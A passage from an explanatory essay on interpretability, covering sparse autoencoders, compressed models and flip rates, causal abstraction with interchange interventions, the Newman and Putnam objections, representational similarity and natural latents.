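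Researchers can at least use the corrections to tell when a proxy is unreliable. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, Haiku refused, but almost everything active on the scrambled words was correction rather than features, so they could not use the proxy to trace where the refusal came from. They had trained the proxy on more ordinary text and weren't surprised that it did badly on such an unusual prompt.

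### Whether the features belong to the network

If sparse autoencoders found the features that a network really uses, different autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. This meaning is unrelated to the role of a canonical system in a comparison.

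Researchers trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of the inserted features improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller autoencoder had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated features already there. The researchers also trained another autoencoder on the features and found that many could be broken down. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

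The penalty on active features helps to explain this. Suppose a network is shown circles, squares and triangles in red, green or blue. An autoencoder with six features can assign one to each shape and one to each colour, so a blue square activates two of them. One with nine features can assign one to each combination, such as "blue square". Both reconstruct every picture perfectly, but the second has fewer features active at a time, so training favours it, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

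Ameisen and colleagues ran into a related problem with Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, and the features became less general as the transcoders grew. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. The advice is reasonable, but it means that the list of features depends partly on the researcher's purpose, as does the list of errors in a score for flat maps.

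Autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that this can happen when their random starting values differ, and see it as a limit on using autoencoders as proxies for a whole network. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders which behave alike need not share the same features. The choice of proxy can also decide the result of an experiment. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used features from several publicly available transcoders to try to steer language models towards different words in poems. Depending on the transcoder, the best result made the new word anywhere from about four times to millions of times as likely, and the order of the results followed the transcoder rather than the language model. Large ratios did not always make the new word likely; in one case,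 its probability rose more than 30,000-fold but only to 0.009.

For a clearer test, Korznikov and colleagues invented 3,200 features, each a direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and created artificial states by adding together about 20 at a time. This gave them a correct list of features to compare with, which nobody has for a real network. In the more realistic version, where a few features were common and most were rare, four leading designs of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth design found 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none, though those three still explained around two thirds of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore get a good reconstruction score whether it finds nearly all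 the features or hardly any.

They also tested autoencoders on real language models, setting part of the autoencoder to random values and restricting how far training could change it. One version, in which each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, did almost as well as a normal autoencoder on all the usual tests. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the normal autoencoder. It scored 0.87, compared with 0.90, for how well a language model could use short descriptions of its features to predict when they would be active, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, for changing one fact about a thing without disturbing others.

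These figures are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they seem, because "close" allowed a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, enough for as much as 36% of its squared length to lie along a learned direction. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 58% and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, so training does improve the results. The more useful lesson is that explained variance should be compared with what random directions achieve. A proxy that always outputs the average state scores zero, but completely random directions already score 58%, so a score of 70% is much less of an achievement than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general.

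### Smaller networks for everyday use

Companies also simplify networks to make them cheaper to run. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, so a model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Pruning* removes weights or whole layers. *Distillation* trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Nobody needs to understand the result, but people usually assume that it will behave like the original, and they usually check this by comparing average accuracy. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the following averages over four standard tests:

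| Model | Original | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | 30% pruned, with a recovery step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 61.7% | 61.5% | 60.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2% | 64.1% | 63.0% | 62.2% |

With 8-bit weights, Qwen3-4B answers about one fewer question in a thousand correctly. That could mean that one right answer became wrong, or that 51 right answers became wrong and 50 wrong ones became right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites earlier evidence that similar accuracy can hide changes in both directions, and adds that a method that is harmless for a model of one size may harm a larger one.

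Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the changes directly. The study made 802 altered copies of 19 models, by quantization, pruning and other means, and gave each copy the same text as its original. At every position it checked whether the two had the same first choice for the next token. The share of positions where they differed is the *flip rate*. Felicio compared it with two measures of how far the probabilities had moved, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the *total variation*:

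TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to token v.

Suppose the original gives "dry" a probability of 0.50, "wet" 0.40 and everything else 0.10, while the copy gives them 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10. The top choice flips from "dry" to "wet". The total variation is 0.06 and the divergence is 0.012 bits. If the probabilities had moved half as far, the total variation would be half as large, 0.03, but the divergence would be about a quarter as large, 0.003 bits. Felicio proves that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the gap between the original's top two probabilities. Half the gap is 0.05 here, so the smaller shift could not have caused a flip.

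Averaged over many positions, total variation was almost equal to the flip rate. The ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A total variation of 0.05 therefore suggests that roughly 5% of first choices will change. No theorem guarantees this, and the typical ratio was 0.91 for one new model tested on computer code. The divergence is harder to interpret, because a few tokens with large changes can dominate its average. Felicio compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The copy with the lower divergence had the higher flip rate in 11% of pairs, while the copy with the lower total variation had the higher flip rate in 1%.

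Even a low flip rate for single tokens can affect many whole answers. If 1% of choices flip independently, only 37% of 100-token answers will contain no flips. Felicio found that disagreements tend to cluster, so the true share of answers without flips is probably higher. But once a model writing freely has chosen a different word, everything after it may change too.

Flips don't necessarily make answers worse. Felicio compared two ways of pruning the same Gemma model that produced nearly the same flip rate on a set of mathematics problems. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while the other raised it by 4.8 points. The two pruned models are about equally unfaithful if the standard is the original network, but very different if the standard is the correct answers. The more accurate one resembles the one-hot proxy that outperformed its network. A company that wants good answers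 should compare the pruned model with the correct answers, but one that has already tested the original and wants those tests to remain valid needs to compare it with the original.

The changes also aren't spread evenly. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), they occurred mostly in cases where the full model was already unsure. Friedman and colleagues mention a similar 2019 finding by Hooker and colleagues, that pruning image-recognition networks does most damage on a subset of pictures that people also tend to find hard. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that heavy pruning barely lowered a Qwen model's performance in English but caused large losses in languages such as Swahili when the model had to write its own answers. The pruned model could still pick many of the lost answers out of a multiple-choice list, so a multiple-choice test, which uses a different translation map, would not have shown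 the damage.

Compression can also change a network's internal workings, so an explanation of the original may not apply to the copy that people use. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports that a quantized model can predict text nearly as well as before even though the features researchers used to interpret it have deteriorated.

The evidence on distillation is thinner, because Felicio's study didn't cover it. However, total variation also predicted the flip rate between large models and smaller relatives with separate weights, with an average error of 3.6%, which suggests the relationship might hold for distilled models too. Tests on unfamiliar inputs are more important for distilled networks than for quantized ones. A quantized network keeps a rounded version of every original weight, so there is some reason to expect it to behave like the original on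 those inputs, while a distilled network has only its training examples in common with the original.

### An open network and too many inputs

Neural networks are the easiest canonical systems to inspect and test. Ecologists can't count every deer, and nobody can read a water shrew's memory. Researchers who have a network's weights can read every number at every step, run the same input twice, and change a single value to see what happens. They can also check a proxy's prediction about a particular input by running the network on that input.

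But researchers can't compare a proxy with its network on every input. With 20 types of bracket, there are about 170 quadrillion balanced sequences just 20 brackets long, and Friedman and colleagues' test sets contained 20,000 sequences each. If a proxy agrees with its network on all of 20,000 randomly chosen sequences, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about one in 6,700 sequences from the same source. That bound doesn't apply to sequences from other sources, and the four-dimensional proxy failed on those.

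Researchers can use their access to the network to search for cases where the stand-in disagrees with it. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal would change the model's predictions most. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions had collapsed. They argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack, so it isn't clear how much of this counts against theirs. Random removals had done far less damage, so testing with those alone would have made the decomposition look much better.

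Friedman and colleagues compare the problem to one in neuroscience. Researchers used to study the retina by showing it simple bars and grids. When they tried more natural scenes, they found cells that respond only to an object moving differently from its background, which no experiment with a single bar could have revealed. Someone studying a network can make the same mistake by testing it on text that is too simple. But they can also examine the weights leading into a puzzling neuron for hints about what input to try next.

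## Reading an algorithm, or another network, into a neural network

The bracket networks that Friedman and colleagues simplified seemed to follow an algorithm people had already written by hand. Testing a guess like this means checking whether a network computes the algorithm's intermediate steps or only reaches the same answers. The network is the object system and the algorithm is the canonical system, even though it is only a hypothesis. The hard part is the translation map, which must specify what in the network represents each step.

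### Swapping an intermediate result

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the basic test using a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. The suspected algorithm first computes S = x + y and then adds z. For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the answer is 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the answer is 15. Running the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) with S replaced by its value from (4, 5, 6) gives 9 + 3 = 12.

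Researchers who think a certain group of neurons holds S can do the same to the network. They run it on (4, 5, 6), record the activity of those neurons, then run it on (1, 2, 3) and replace the neurons' activity with the recording. If they are right, the network will output 12. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, calls this an *interchange intervention*.

A single successful swap proves little, because a network that added y and z first, and held that sum in the same neurons, would also output 12 (1 + 11). Swapping in the activity from (4, 5, 9) instead would distinguish the two algorithms: the network would output 12 under the hypothesized algorithm and 15 under the alternative. About 7% of all pairs of inputs fail to distinguish them, so the hypothesis has to hold across many swaps.

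Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement as a formula. If N is the network and A is the algorithm, then

τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(A_ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i

Here N_i is the network after intervention i, ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. A good coarse-graining in physics meets a similar condition, but for the passage of time rather than for changes an experimenter makes.

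Networks rarely pass every test, so researchers usually report the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. In their main experiment, Geiger, Lu and colleagues studied networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences such as "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT scored 88% on the hardest test, and an older design scored 46%. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the step-by-step logic behind the correct answers, while the older design showed no sign of doing so.

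### Variables spread over several neurons

A network may hold an intermediate result without keeping it in neurons of its own. Suppose the adding network has two neurons, with activities

h₁ = S + z and h₂ = S − z

and outputs h₁. For (1, 2, 3) the activities are 6 and 0, and for (4, 5, 6) they are 15 and 3. Swapping the first neuron gives an output of 15 and swapping the second leaves it at 6, so neither gives the predicted 12. But half the sum of the two activities is S, and half the difference is z. A researcher can take S = 9 from the second input, keep z = 3 from the first, and convert back to h₁ = 12 and h₂ = 6. The output is then 12, as the algorithm predicts.

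Researchers don't usually know the right mixture in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) proposes *distributed alignment search*, which learns one by adjusting a rotation of the network's activity until swaps have the predicted effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe its use on a network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, as they do when the objects within each pair differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers couldn't match this algorithm to separate groups of neurons, but they found it after rotating the network's activity.

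*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect match between the results of interventions doesn't show where the network holds each of the algorithm's variables. Locating them also requires a translation map that assigns each one a separate part of the network, or of the rotated activity.

### No error and a large loss

A simple model can pass every intervention test and still not be a full substitute for a detailed one. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) shows this with an invented example about smoking. In the detailed model, which is treated as canonical, stress from a person's environment affects whether they smoke, and both stress and smoking affect whether they get cancer. The simpler model keeps only smoking and cancer.

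Zennaro and colleagues compare probabilities using the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. If m is the average of two sets of probabilities p and q, then

J(p, q) = √[½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (Their printed definition leaves out the square root, but their figures include it.) With natural logarithms, J runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 0.83 for probabilities with no outcome in common. They use it to define two measures:

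- The *abstraction error* compares the two routes for an intervention, which are to intervene in the detailed model and translate the result, or to translate first and intervene in the simple model. It is the largest J between the two results, over all interventions and all the variables they could affect.
- The *information loss* compares the probabilities of all the detailed states with those someone would reconstruct from the simple model. If several detailed states correspond to one simple state, the reconstruction divides its probability equally among them.

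Forcing everyone to smoke gives a cancer rate of 62% in both models, and preventing everyone from smoking gives 12% in both, so the abstraction error is zero. But only 24% of people smoke in the detailed model, compared with 80% in the simple one, and the information loss is about 0.44. The probability that a person without cancer smokes is 63% in the simple model but 12% in the detailed one.

| Simple model | Abstraction error | Information loss |
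|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer, with 80% smokers | 0 | 0.44 |
| The same, but translating "smoker" as "non-smoker" and "cancer" as "no cancer" | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Smoking and cancer, with 20% smokers | 0 | 0.24 |
| A single state for everything | 0 | 0.37 |

The last row is the most troubling. Its one-state model makes no wrong predictions about interventions because it makes no predictions at all, like Jenner's empty model. It even has a lower information loss than the first model, because treating all eight detailed states as equally likely is closer to the truth than using the wrong smoking rate. Zennaro and colleagues suggest choosing the simple model that minimizes the error plus λ times the loss, but they leave the choice of λ to the user.

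Their "information loss" measures both omission and distortion. Correcting the smoking rate lowers it from 0.44 to 0.24 without adding any variables, so much of the 0.44 came from a false number rather than from missing detail. Most of what remains comes from splitting people equally between the two stress levels, although 80% of them have the same level.

### How to match anything to anything

If nothing restricts the translation map, some map will match almost any system to almost any other, so a search for the best map can succeed even when the two systems have little in common.

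The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, a response to the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In *The Analysis of Matter*, published the year before, Russell defended what Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, call a causal theory of perception. Russell thought that physics gives people knowledge only of the world's structure, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not of what those things or relations are. Newman objected that knowing only this structure amounts to knowing almost nothing. Suppose a theory consists only of the claim that there are three things, and that some relation holds between the first and second and between the second and third, but between no others. This is true of a teapot, a bicycle and the Moon, because we can define a relation that holds just between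 the teapot and the bicycle and between the bicycle and the Moon. We could do the same with any three objects, so we learn from the theory only how many things there are.

Quine's proxy functions replace the objects and keep the pattern, whereas Newman kept the objects and invented a relation to fit the pattern. Russell could reply that only real or important relations count, but Newman saw that this requires knowing more about relations than their structure. Russell's April 1928 letter to Newman about the objection is usually read as a concession. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published text is missing a "not", and that this changes our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge.

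Sixty years later the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation. A simple traffic light turns red, green and amber in turn. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so someone can label its state at noon "red", its state a minute later "green" and so on. If a matching sequence of states were enough to run a program, the rock would be running the traffic light's program. David Chalmers replied that the match must also cover what would happen in other circumstances, and that each part of the program's state needs its own part of the physical system. For example, a traffic light may change early when a pedestrian presses a button, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that.

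Interchange interventions meet much of Chalmers's demand, because they test what would happen if an intermediate result were different. In 2025 it turned out that this isn't enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task matches any neural network that performs it, provided the map can be as complicated as necessary. They make five assumptions:

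1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activity in any layer.
3. Some activity in each layer would produce any given output.
4. The network has enough neurons in enough layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The adding network shows roughly why this works. Each input produces different activity, so a complicated map can identify the input, calculate x + y itself and record the result as S. After a swap, S is 9 but the rest of the map's record is still for (1, 2, 3). This combination never occurs when the network runs normally, so the map can convert it into any activity that makes the network output 12, and the swap succeeds even though the map did the addition.

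Such maps exist in theory but might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried training some, using reversible neural networks. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm first checks whether the two names appear in the same order both times, then chooses a name. The researchers tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. But before training, when the weights were still random, the algorithm matched models of every size almost perfectly. After training, the match was less accurate for the two smallest. The untrained models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

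Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, such a network does implement the algorithm. With the right map, an experimenter can control the network exactly as the algorithm describes, and control is much of what people want from a causal explanation. But they deny that every such match explains the network, because explanations should also help people predict what it will do in new situations. That distinction is reasonable, but the random language models are hard to accept even as minimal cases, because they can't do the task at all without the map.

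### Which maps to allow

The most common restriction is that the map must be linear, which means it can only add up activities with fixed weights, as in the example with h₁ and h₂. The usual justification is that each layer of a network begins by doing the same to its inputs, so a later layer can use a linearly stored variable immediately but would need more computation to extract other variables. Linear maps also tracked learning in the experiment with names, where the largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps and linear swaps became more accurate as it improved. A complicated map succeeded at every stage, so it couldn't show when the model had learned anything.

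However, networks don't have to store everything linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol in the direction of their activity and the symbol's position in the size of that activity. A researcher who uses only linear maps could miss this. The restriction can also affect conclusions about where a network holds a variable. In the task with two pairs of objects, linear swaps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the comparisons had become harder to manipulate there. With a complicated map, the difference between layers disappeared.

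Nor are linear maps always safe. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give the example of a network that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Suppose its activity includes two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and nothing in the network uses it for choosing a verb. The second, n, is −1 for both because both are singular, and the network chooses a plural verb when n is above zero. Now let the map use the coordinates

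u = g and v = n − 2g

For "the man", u is −1 and v is 1. Replacing u with the woman's value of 1 while keeping v gives n = v + 2u = 3, so the network writes "the man are". The opposite swap gives n = −5 and a singular verb. Changing g alone would have no effect on the verb, but these swaps make it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb's number. This happens because the map matches gender, which the network does not use, to a variable that affects the verb's number.

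This happened in a real case where the hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, and researchers had suggested that it uses a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not make this work consistently. A rotation followed by a linear stretch of just two dimensions worked well in the best layer, but the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. Deleting both dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model wasn't using them to carry, though it isn't conclusive because networks can compensate for deleted parts. In a genuine case, subject-verb agreement, where the subject's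 number does determine the verb, the two corresponding directions could be aligned.

A second restriction is to require a simple map. A simple map can do little of the algorithm's computation itself, so if it succeeds, the network is probably doing more of it. In the experiment with names, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. But it is hard to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument years earlier about *probes*, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activity. Some measured how easily a probe could memorize arbitrary labels, and others measured how many bits it took to describe the probe, but they never agreed on a rule.

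The third restriction is that a match must hold for new inputs. A map that has memorized its training examples can't be used to predict the rest of the network's behaviour. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their maps on names that were not in the training data, accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the restriction should come from the aim of predicting behaviour on new inputs. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces uses a general algorithm for sameness, the child should also be able to compare arrows, and a network that uses the algorithm should be able to compare unfamiliar symbols.

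Generalization seems the best justified of the three, because it tests what people want from a match, and the other two are useful mainly as ways to achieve it. But the strength of the test depends on how new the inputs are. Complicated maps generalized to further examples of the same kind, even for random networks, and the parasite features also passed on fresh sentences and sums. A convincing test therefore needs inputs that differ systematically from those used to fit the map. It also helps to run the same search on an untrained network, where any success must come largely from the map, and to delete the supposed variable to see whether the network needs it.

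Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, calls resemblances of structure "practically unconstrained", so structure alone can't determine what a brain state represents. In his theory, the state's causal history determines which thing it is about, and structure determines what it attributes to that thing. This would answer Newman's objection in the case of the teapot, because a theory prompted by observations of three planets is about those planets. It helps less with the adding network, because the same three inputs cause everything that happens inside it.

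### Comparing two networks

Researchers sometimes want to compare two networks without treating either as correct. They can't simply pair up the neurons, because the networks may have different numbers of them and distribute the same variable in different ways. *Representational similarity analysis*, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008 for comparing brain activity with computer models, doesn't require a pairing. The researcher shows both networks the same inputs and, for each network, lists the distances between the activity patterns that every two inputs produce. The score is the correlation between the two lists. Churchland's way of matching two road maps by their distances relies on much the same idea.

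The score can be high for networks that respond to completely different things. Suppose one network detects only whether a picture contains an animal or a vehicle, and another only whether the background is grass or road. If the test pictures show two animals on grass and two vehicles on roads, both networks group the animals together and the vehicles together, so the correlation is 1. If the pictures instead show an animal on grass, an animal on a road, a vehicle on grass and a vehicle on a road, the correlation is −0.5, although neither network has changed. Marin Dujmović and colleagues have shown that confounds of this kind can produce high scores between systems that work differently. Large sets of natural photographs contain many such confounds.

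The score also favours features that take up a lot of a network's activity. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann trained networks to compute simple and complex features equally accurately. The simple features usually accounted for much more of the variation in activity, though the networks needed both. To see the effect on similarity scores, suppose each of two networks computes one simple and one complex feature. Each feature has two equally common values, unrelated to the others, and the network stores a simple one as ±3 and a complex one as ±1. Using squared distances and one input for every combination of features, the scores are:

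| What the two networks share | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| The simple feature, but not the complex one | 0.99 |
| The complex feature, but not the simple one | −0.20 |
| Either one, if all features are stored as ±1 | 0.30 |

In every row, the networks share one feature out of two. Someone who saw only the 0.99 score would probably think they were nearly identical.

### Do networks converge?

These problems affect the evidence for a much larger claim. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. In one test, they used about a thousand captioned pictures. They found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network's activity and its caption's ten nearest in a language model's, then calculated the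 overlap. Better language models had more overlap with vision networks. They favour the explanation that pictures and text come from the same world, and that a network with more tasks has fewer ways to perform them all.

The highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of 1. Chance would give about 0.01, so the networks share something, but most of their neighbours still differ. Huh, Cheung and colleagues say they don't know whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

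Evidence since then supports a narrower version of the claim. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) found a way to translate between the internal codes of different text models without any examples of the same text in both codes. This would hardly be possible unless the codes had similar shapes. However, the models all learned from human text for similar purposes, so the result doesn't show that very different systems would converge. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores even when there is no real relationship between their codes. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall shape disappeared, but there was still some overlap between networks in which items were close neighbours.

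The Keplerian and Newtonian networks of Liu and colleagues are also evidence against a strong version of the claim that networks good at the same task learn the same variables, since these two did not. The task may have been too narrow, though, and the two networks had access to different numbers of past positions.

### Variables that two models must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one model's variables must be obtainable from another's. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Each person's latent must satisfy *mediation*, which means it accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂, so that once the latent is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it also satisfies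 *redundancy*, which means Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose two newspapers in different towns both report whether the region was dry or wet, and each adds its own town's football result. The weather is a natural latent because it is the only thing that connects the two newspapers and a reader can get it from either one. Bob might instead use a latent that combines the weather with the first town's football result, which also accounts for the connection. Alice can get the weather from Bob's latent by ignoring the football. But if Alice's latent included the first town's result and Bob's included the second's, neither could work out the other's latent from their own.

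The main theorem is that Alice can be sure of getting her latent from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, she can get it from Bob's because his latent accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂, and so must contain any information available from both. Conversely, Bob may use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she can get her latent from each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition.

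Few real variables meet these conditions exactly. If the second newspaper misprints the weather one day in ten, and dry and wet days are equally common, no variable satisfies both. The first newspaper's report still accounts for the connection, but a reader of the second has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove an approximate version, which says that the uncertainty about a redundant variable Λ′, for someone who knows a mediating variable Λ, is at most

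H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where the two terms on the right measure how far the conditions fail, in bits. In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often. The two batches nearly always agree, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Since the tosses are independent for anyone who knows the bias, the first term is zero, and the bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

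The temperature of a gas is a more important example. Any reasonably large region of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of its temperature, and the detailed states of distant regions are otherwise almost unrelated. A system with limited capacity that predicts one part of the gas from another therefore has good reason to track the temperature and little else, and Wentworth and Lorell expect many different minds to do so. This offers an explanation for convergence that doesn't depend on similarity scores.

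The theorem avoids Newman's objection because Alice and Bob already agree about what X₁ and X₂ are, so they can't match their models by inventing relations between arbitrary things. Needing that agreement is also the theorem's main limitation, because two networks may make different predictions or divide the world into different parts. There may also be no natural latent for the parts they share. Even when there is one, the theorem guarantees only that some function turns Bob's latent into Alice's, and that function could be as complicated as the maps that match algorithms to untrained networks. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to work out which of their words correspond to which natural latents.
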